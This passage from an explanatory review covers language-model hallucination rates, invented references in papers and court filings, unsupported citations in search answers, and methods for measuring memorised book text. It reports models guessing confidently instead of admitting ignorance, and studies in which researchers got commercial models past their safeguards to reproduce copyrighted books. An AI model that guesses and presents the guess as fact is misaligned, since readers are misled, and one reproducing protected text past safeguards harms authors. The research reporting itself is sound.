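Here s is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of statements in the training text, and δ is again the model's calibration error. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 18.0% for 100 million statements. The minimum is much lower for small collections, at 7.7% for one million statements.

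References fit this account only partly, because a title gives some hint of the field and the journal. But *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models were more likely to invent information about concepts that were rarer in their training data. In its own tests, models treated nonexistent concepts much like rare ones.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give credit for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess never scores lower than "I don't know" and sometimes scores higher, so a developer who trains a model to score well on such tests trains it to guess.

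They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Under the usual scoring, a model with 60% confidence in its answer has an expected score of 0.6 points if it answers. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 and the model should decline to answer.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that only base models inevitably invent things. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise says "I don't know", never invents anything. If they are right, finished models could differ greatly in how often they guess.

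The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, drops questions that had become too easy. The firm calculates the share of wrong answers, as opposed to partial answers or none, among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The table combines rates from the benchmark's page and the firm's October and November 2026 articles about new models.

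| Model | Effort setting | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The low rates support the claim that developers can prevent most guessing, since all these models began by learning to predict text. The high rates are consistent with the argument about scoring but don't confirm it, because they don't show how each company trained its model.

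A low guess rate also doesn't make a model knowledgeable. The very small LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest rates, 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79%, and had the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model was wrong on about 12% of all questions, more than half of those it didn't get right. Under that scoring, answering raises the expected score whenever a model's chance of being right is above 50%, so a model can score well while guessing often. The questions also ask for facts rather than references, so the rates for invented references may differ.

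### Invented references in papers and court filings

Some authors copy invented references into their own work. Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist. The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

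Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. They searched for each title in two large databases, used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, and looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some genuine references go unmatched in these searches, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references over the level before language models were widely used.

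By August 2025 this increase amounted to 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and humanities. Assuming the trends continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 invented references entered the four collections in 2025.

The two studies' totals differ widely. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives the total from Topaz and colleagues' *Lancet* study as 4,046 invented references over about three years, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The totals differ partly because Topaz and colleagues identified fabrications individually and left out references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented reference may well lack. Practical Neurology reports that they also didn't estimate how many fabrications they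 had missed. Zhao and colleagues' figure is a statistical excess, so it could include other kinds of error that became more common after 2022. The rise is therefore better established than the exact number of invented references, and both studies found that it was steepest from mid-2024.

Neither study observed authors using a model. Topaz and colleagues say they can't determine the cause, and mention paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. Zhao and colleagues have indirect evidence that language models are a major cause. Unmatched references were more common in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). Most of the affected papers contained only a few such references among many real ones, which suggests that authors accepted references from a model without checking them all.

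Reviewers often miss invented references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. AI specialists miss them too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, where three to five reviewers had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

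Courts have faced the same problem since 2023, when a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such decisions. On 12 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). A separate count by the barrister Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 confirmed and suspected UK cases in October.

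These counts can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI. They also miss any invented case that nobody noticed. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

Search gives a model real pages to cite, but its answers can still fail the reader in four ways. The table uses the opening date of the Aldermoor Bridge as an example.

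| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| No citation | The answer gives 1931 without a source |
| Invented source | The answer links to an archive page that never existed |
| Unsupported claim | The answer links to a real archive page that gives no date |
| Uncredited source | The system took the date from the archive page but cites only a tourist guide |

The newest broad test of systems with search checks separately whether links work and whether the linked pages support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with links in response to 130 research questions. A program paired each claim with its link and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

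| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A reader who only checks that the link opens a relevant page would therefore miss most of the failures. The scoring in the last column may be too strict, though, because the program applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and the judge, when uncertain, counted a claim as unsupported. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand.

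When Onweller and colleagues tested two models, more searching made the citations less accurate. As the limit on tool uses rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links stayed just as relevant. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, have a similar weakness. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an analysis by the AI company Oumi for the New York Times. Of 1,609 overviews by Gemini 3, 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. The sources supported 67% of individual claims.

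Oumi also compared Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 on 158 questions. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 89% to 94%, but the share answered correctly with at least one unsupported claim also rose, from 37% to 56%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but those shares were about 42% and 60%.

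Google objected that the questions, from a test called SimpleQA, don't resemble what people search for and that some of the reference answers are wrong. Wrong reference answers would affect the correctness figures more than the support figures. A bigger problem is that Oumi compared each overview only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it would have missed support elsewhere on the same page. Oumi also used its own model as the judge, though a manual check of 25 correct overviews found few errors.

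Journalists reached similar conclusions about news without using an AI judge. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They assessed more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a BBC/EBU toolkit based on the study. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources and 20% had major factual errors. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* notes that Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. These products have changed since then, but *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a newer UK test in which the charity Full Fact put 22 questions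 to chatbots every day, still found that they attributed claims to sources inconsistently.

Specialised tools also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which leading legal research tools with retrieval gave false or unsupported information at rates of 17% to 33%. In *BizSage* (2026), the developers of a research agent tested it against others. One rival, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. A check that looks only for invented sources would pass nearly all of its references.

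The differences between models and the effect of search depth suggest that design affects how often claims lack support. A developer can also add a program that checks each claim against the cited page. But no model in these tests came close to supporting every claim, and the checking programs make errors too, so design only partly explains this failure.

### Links to pages that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems that answered research questions. If a link failed, they looked for an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. A copy showed that the page had once existed. If there was no copy, they counted the link as invented, although the archive may never have saved the page.

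By this test, between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's links were invented. The highest rate came from the "deep research" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches repeatedly and writes long reports. OpenAI's equivalent had 10.1% dead links but only 3.5% invented ones, so most of its dead links had once led to real pages. For four other OpenAI models with search, every dead link counted as invented, which suggests that those models were writing addresses themselves instead of copying them from search results.

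The rate of dead links also varied by subject. In a second test with questions from experts in 32 fields, 17.4% of the links that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave for questions about health and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% for mathematics. For health, the rates were 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test didn't examine what the pages said, so the working links might not have supported the medical claims.

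Rao and colleagues then gave these three models an 83-line link-checking tool and let them correct their answers. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it, but most of a sample of these led to live pages when opened in a real browser. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. A developer could avoid this by having an ordinary program delete any link that the system didn't retrieve. Whether a system gives invented links therefore depends on how it is designed, at least if it can search.

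### Missing and uncredited sources

Systems can also leave out sources they have. The AI Disclosures Project's study covered 11 models with search from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity in March and April 2025. About 30% of answers cited nothing, including 92% of those from Google's Gemini models and 25% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o models. Some of the uncited answers had no page to credit, because the system's search log recorded no visit to any website in 15.6% of all cases.

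Perplexity's models usually cited something, but they typically visited ten relevant pages and left five uncited. Those five may not all have contributed to the answer, since the study treated every page in the log as relevant. A leave-one-out test could show which pages affected the answer, but outsiders can't run one without the full text that the system gave the model.

The logs may be incomplete. GPT-4o's citations matched its logs almost perfectly, but 7% of them were to pages missing from the logs. OpenAI may have removed pages from the logs, or the model may have cited some pages from memory. If a company logs only the pages its model cites, comparing the citations with the logs can't reveal pages the model used without credit.

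Companies choose whether their systems show citations and list every page they opened, and regulators can require companies to change these designs. On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed new rules on Google's search services. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI, and to explain clearly how it uses that content. Google must also attribute publishers' content more clearly and visibly in AI-generated search results, according to Digital Watch's *UK CMA targets AI search content use in new Google conduct requirements*. Better attribution could reduce the number of missing and uncredited sources, but making links more visible doesn't ensure that the linked pages support the claims they are cited for.

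## Measuring how much source text a model has memorised

A language model's weights may contain text from its training data. Researchers estimate how much by giving the model the start of a passage from that data and checking whether it continues with the rest.

### The standard test

The usual test takes a 100-token passage from the training data and prompts the model with the first 50 tokens, called the prefix. The test succeeds if the model's next 50 tokens, about 37 words, match the rest of the passage exactly. The model always picks the most probable next token, so it produces the same output every time. The test suits completion models, which continue whatever text they are given, because a chatbot might comment on the passage instead.

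Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used a version that allows for randomness, as in ordinary use. It calculates the probability that the model will write the whole continuation:

p = Π p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), multiplied over t = 51 to 100

If the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%, the continuation has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A user would need an average of about 194 attempts to see it once. The standard test would count this passage as a success every time, because a token with a probability of 90% is the most probable one.

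The standard test can also miss passages that users would often see. Suppose a model assigns 100% probability to 49 of a passage's 50 tokens, but for the remaining one it assigns 40% to the correct token and 45% to a wrong one. The test would always miss this passage, even though it would appear in 40% of answers.

Researchers can find p in a single run, rather than thousands, by giving the model all 100 tokens and reading off the probability of each correct one. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, p was 35.2% in the 30-billion-weight version of Meta's first Llama model, so a user would need fewer than three attempts on average.

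Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, or once in a thousand attempts. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the model must give 50 correct tokens in a row an average probability of about 87% (a geometric mean) to reach it.

### Why the match has to be long

A capable model can predict some text it has never seen, because ordinary English contains many common phrases. The probability of a lucky match falls quickly with length:

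| Probability of each token | Probability of 10 tokens | Probability of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 87.1% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | About 1 in 10¹⁵ |

If a model gives each token about an even chance, a 10-token continuation can pass the 0.1% threshold, but a 50-token continuation has practically no chance of matching the source.

Researchers can find out how many matches are false by running the same test on text the model can't have seen, called a negative control. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data with 5,000 from articles dated after its training data ended.

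In the standard test with 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, estimated from the newer articles, was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. That 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to match training text.

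A strict standard misses short memorised texts. The 30-word inscription on the Aldermoor Bridge is only about 40 tokens long, so a model could recite it perfectly and still not meet the standard.

In measuring memorisation, the prompt matters as much as the length of the reproduced passage, because a chatbot that repeats a long passage the user has typed in is only copying. When the researchers asked the chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it, it succeeded equally often with both.

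Less obvious cases have the same problem. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen quotation, and treats success as evidence of memorisation. The researchers used it to get a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from Llama 2 13B, but it also worked for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show that the model memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

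### Whole books

Cooper and colleagues adapted the probability test to measure how much of a particular book a model has memorised. Their program takes a window of 100 tokens at the start of the book, calculates p for its second half, moves forward ten characters and repeats. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so it produces about 27,000 overlapping windows. The overlap helps because outsiders don't know where the developer cut the text in training, and a passage may be easier to extract from one starting point than another. The result is the book's coverage:

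coverage = characters inside at least one extracted continuation ÷ all characters in the book

The 2026 version of the study covers 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books come from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the others to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

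Measured with 50-token prefixes, most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised more than any other model, had memorised less than 2% of the text of most of the 200 books. But it had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

The table gives percentage coverage at thresholds stricter than 0.1%. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The developers of all three models trained them on Books3.

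| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

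Before this study, researchers usually reported an average over random passages from the training data. For Llama 3.1 70B and Books3, that average is about 0.6%. A low average is little evidence about any particular book, so this figure is compatible with the near-total coverage of *1984*. If a model had memorised 1,000 of 200,000 equally long books in full and nothing else, its average would be only 0.5%.

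Coverage also differs between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, it was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. The section "What raises and lowers memorisation" covers the causes.

Coverage also depends on how much of the book researchers supply in each prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For other books, longer prefixes made little difference. Coverage measured with short prefixes may therefore understate how much of a book the model has memorised.

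Even with short prefixes, nobody could use this test to get a book they didn't already have. They would need at least half the text for the prompts, and some passages would take hundreds of attempts, with no way to recognise the right one. Haviv and colleagues raise a similar objection, that attempts at extraction themselves add information.

Another experiment largely avoids that objection. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and had it continue from its own output. When it stopped at the end of a chapter, their program added the next chapter heading. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and other formatting. The researchers call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most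 of the books they tested.

### Testing text the model can't have seen

Cooper and colleagues ran two negative controls on books. The first used a different model, Microsoft's Phi 4, which, unlike the Llama models, was not trained on whole copyrighted books. They gave it prefixes of up to 800 tokens from *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model reproduced text in only four small areas, all of them famous quotations that appear widely online, including a passage from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

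The second control tested the same Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the training data for Llama 3.1 ended in July 2024. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel by Emily Henry, only the copyright notice and popular quotations reached the 0.1% threshold. Among the rest, only one of about 62,000 passages reached a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, even with prefixes of 200 tokens or more.

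These controls are good evidence that the test doesn't mistake ordinary prediction for memorisation. But the exceptions matter for attribution, because a model can memorise a passage of a book without having trained on the book if other sources quote it. The seven largest models in the study had all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, and both contain quotations that many websites repeat.

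### Memorised but practically out of reach

The highest probability for new text was about 13 orders of magnitude below the 0.1% threshold. Passages with probabilities between these two values may be memorised, but the test does not count them.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* therefore sets a separate threshold for each book. The researchers paired a book from Llama 3.1's training data with one the same author published after training ended. They removed quotations from older works, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in the recent *Hunger Games* novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then took the highest probability the model assigned to any remaining passage, rounded it up, and used it as the threshold for the older book.

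For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

Most of this text would never appear in an answer. The chance of seeing a passage at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 10⁻²¹, it takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of generating the continuation at least once. At a thousand attempts a second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers treat 100,000 attempts as a realistic limit, which requires p to be at least about 0.003%. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* can be extracted word for word at that threshold, or 18.7% if up to five tokens in each continuation can differ.

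The lower thresholds are less well supported than the original one, because each depends on a single comparison book and has no known error rate. However, raising them 100,000-fold lowers the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* only from 68.5% to 55.6%, so small errors in the threshold would change the result little.

A larger difficulty is deciding whether these passages count as memorised. They are far more probable than comparable new prose, so the weights must contain information about them. But Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition also requires that a near-exact copy can be reconstructed from the model, and it's debatable whether a passage meets that condition if producing it would take longer than the age of the universe. The researchers propose using "extractable memorisation" only for text that passes the comparison with new prose and can appear within a realistic number of attempts.

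### Commercial models

Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models, and outsiders often can't see the probabilities of individual tokens. Researchers therefore have to compare a model's output with the original book.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that appears in the output in long, almost word-for-word blocks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied directly with requests for text from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and recall was 76.8% for Gemini and 70.3% for Grok. The safeguards on the other two models sometimes failed, and recall for the same book was 95.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

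Most experiments recovered much less. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and recall was usually 10% or lower. Even this may overstate the typical result, because they mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised.

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% figure partly reflects the company's safeguards rather than how much text the model has memorised. The settings also differed between models, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the models.

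The researchers told the four companies about the problem in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems in December. The companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, which may differ in how much they have memorised and in their safeguards.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

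*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after further training on other books.

The researchers trained the models on books by one author to turn plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 books left out of this training and collected 100 outputs for each summary. Any memorised text from these books must have come from the models' original training. After further training on Haruki Murakami's books alone, the models produced long matches with books by other authors.

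Their measure is also called coverage, but it differs from the one Cooper and colleagues used. A word counts as covered if it belongs to a run of at least five words that appears in both the book and any of the outputs. Before the further training, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%. Afterwards, the average across the three models was 35.2% for other books by the author they had been trained on, and 48.5% for books by other authors when the models had been trained on Murakami.

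In a reply from September 2026, Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measure is invalid. (Cooper also co-wrote the other three studies in this section.) The main objections are:

- **Five words are too few.** Researchers normally require about 37. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel, and the outputs for each book were about 100 times as long as the book itself, which leaves plenty of room for coincidence. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output contained more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was supposed to reproduce.
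- **The prompts can supply the wording.** The summaries were about half as long as the passages and kept events in the same order. The researchers discarded runs of five words that also appeared in the summary, but a model can build a match from separate pieces. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and going down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the book.
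- **There was no control on unseen books.** The same procedure on books published after the models' training would have shown how much coverage arises without memorisation.

Cooper also points out that covered words are scattered among other text, and someone would need the book to pick them out and put them in order. Therefore, 90% coverage doesn't mean a user could obtain 90% of the book. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs for GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500.

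Cooper accepts the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, as genuine extraction, and thinks it very plausible that further training could reveal huge amounts of memorised text in commercial models. Cooper disputes how much of each book this experiment recovered.

The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* doesn't cite Cooper's reply, but it contains evidence on some of these points. One addition is a breakdown of the covered words by the length of the longest match that includes them, in percent:

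| Length of match | Trained on Murakami, tested on other authors | Trained and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6 | 89.8 |
| 10–19 words | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| 20–49 words | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| 50 words or more | 5.6 | 1.7 |

These figures support Cooper's first objection. In the Murakami experiments, average coverage was 48.5%, but matches of at least 20 words accounted for only about 6% of the average book, and matches of at least 50 words for about 3%. The usual standard of 37 words would give a result between those last two figures.

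The models reproduced some books far more than average. Counting only matches of more than 50 words, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 41.6% of *Sapiens*. Neither coincidence nor the wording of a summary could plausibly explain so many matches of this length.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage arises by chance. Coverage averaged 0.9% when they compared books with unrelated books, and 11.1% when they compared books with outputs written from summaries of unrelated books. Both figures are well below the main results, so common phrases alone can't explain those results. But this test doesn't address the second objection, because a summary of one book can't supply the names and events of another.

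To test whether the summaries revealed the passages' wording, the researchers measured how closely each summary resembled its passage and compared this with the longest match in the model's outputs. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.09. This is good evidence that the longest matches don't come from the summaries, but weaker evidence about coverage, which consists mostly of short matches. If every summary revealed a similar amount, coverage would rise for every passage without producing a correlation.

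Liu and colleagues also found that the three models had similar coverage of the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90. They attribute this to shared training data. However, all three models received summaries of the same passages, so wording in the summaries could also make their results similar.

Another experiment used invented stories instead of real books for the further training. GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% before any further training to 19.4% afterwards. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the original training data, raised coverage about as much as training on Murakami. Liu and colleagues conclude that familiar text reactivates what the models had memorised. Cooper suggests that training on literary prose may instead make a model better at turning a detailed summary into the kind of wording a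 novelist would use.

The clearest evidence that chatbot training can hide memorised text comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released versions from before and after that training. On the books Liu and colleagues tested, coverage reached 92.0% for the original version, with matching stretches of up to 2,680 words. Coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% for the chat version, then rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after further training on Murakami. Although these percentages have the same weaknesses as the others, a matching stretch of 2,680 words is too long to be a coincidence.

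The revised paper still has no test on books published after the models' training. If such books had an average coverage of 25%, for example, about half of the 48.5% that Liu and colleagues report in the Murakami experiments could be explained without memorisation. If their average were close to 11%, most of the 48.5% would still be evidence of memorisation.

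## Reuse of source text and ideas in ordinary answers

Most people use a language model to get a letter, an explanation or working code, not to extract its training text. If part of the answer is copied, they may pass it on without knowing.

### Counting overlap with the web

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Rwanda. These companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers compared the answers with 10 terabytes of web text dating from March 2022 or earlier. They counted a string of 50 or more characters as reproduced if it appeared verbatim in that web text, excluding anything the model could have copied from the prompt.

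overlap rate = characters inside matching strings ÷ all characters in the answer

The average rate ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations with older models. Expository writing had 3 to 10 times as much overlap as creative writing. Encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%, while half of the short stories written for prompts from a Reddit fiction forum contained no matching string.

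About 2.5% of answers contained a copied run of 100 characters, but only about one in 10,000 contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. A few answers consisted almost entirely of existing text, often pieced together from several pages. Telling the models not to copy lowered the average for Meta's Llama 3.1 models from around 16% to around 6%, but some answers still contained copied runs of 600 to 700 characters.

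### What a human baseline shows

Fifty characters is only about nine words, so the overlap rate counts common phrases as well as rarer text. One of the Llama models wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", a fifty-character phrase that anyone might write without a source. Claude 3 Opus wrote "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which appears on only a handful of web pages.

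All prose shares short runs of words with other prose. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, found that when sentences did not appear in full in a model's training text, their longest matches with it still averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens. Larger training sets also contain more sentences in full. Of 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers, 358 appeared in full in a training set of about 460 billion tokens and 826 in one of about 6 trillion, though some may match because the volunteers' sentences are online.

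Aerni and colleagues therefore ran the same search on human writing: stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' training ended. The median overlap was zero for all three kinds of human writing, but as high as 7.5% for models. Human film reviews had an average overlap of over 7%, mostly because of plagiarism. Of the 135 human reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older reviews on the same website and 21 copied reviews from other sites.

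The baseline shows that the models' overlap is higher than one would expect from people writing on the same subjects, but not that the models copied particular documents, because a program that favours probable wording may also produce more stock phrases than a person does. In a further test, overlap was almost twice as high in news articles about events before the end of a model's training as in articles about later events. This suggests memorisation, but the web collection also contained no reports of the later events, so there was less text to match. The longest runs are better evidence of copying, since a preference for common phrases can't plausibly produce 1,000 identical characters.

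### Newer models

Studies from 2026 mostly look for longer matches, so their rates will be lower than those from 2024 even if the models behave the same. Barmina and colleagues tested three open models and searched the models' actual training data. They counted outputs that matched the data for at least 50 consecutive tokens, about 37 words.

| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
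| A new sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |

With no prompt, the rate for OLMo 3 32B was 41.4%, and most of the matches the researchers inspected were coding exercises or other code. Extraction tests that start from training documents can therefore miss text a model produces unprompted. These were base models, so the rates may not apply to chatbots.

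*Mimir* (2026) reports a similar check on a model with fewer than 2 billion weights. Only two of about 141 million training documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the model's output on 1,000 ordinary prompts in English and Danish.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports a test of several OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Sol. Researchers gave the models the titles and abstracts of real research papers and had them write the rest. Some of the originals dated from 2019 and were probably in the training data. The researchers then looked for 8-word and 13-word sequences that each generated paper shared with the body of its original. The overlap was similar for the 2019 papers and the other originals, so they concluded that the models did not reproduce the 2019 papers. GPT-4o's overlap was slightly higher, probably because it nearly copied parts of the abstract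 it had been given. The test can't detect text copied from sources other than the original paper.

### Searching real conversations

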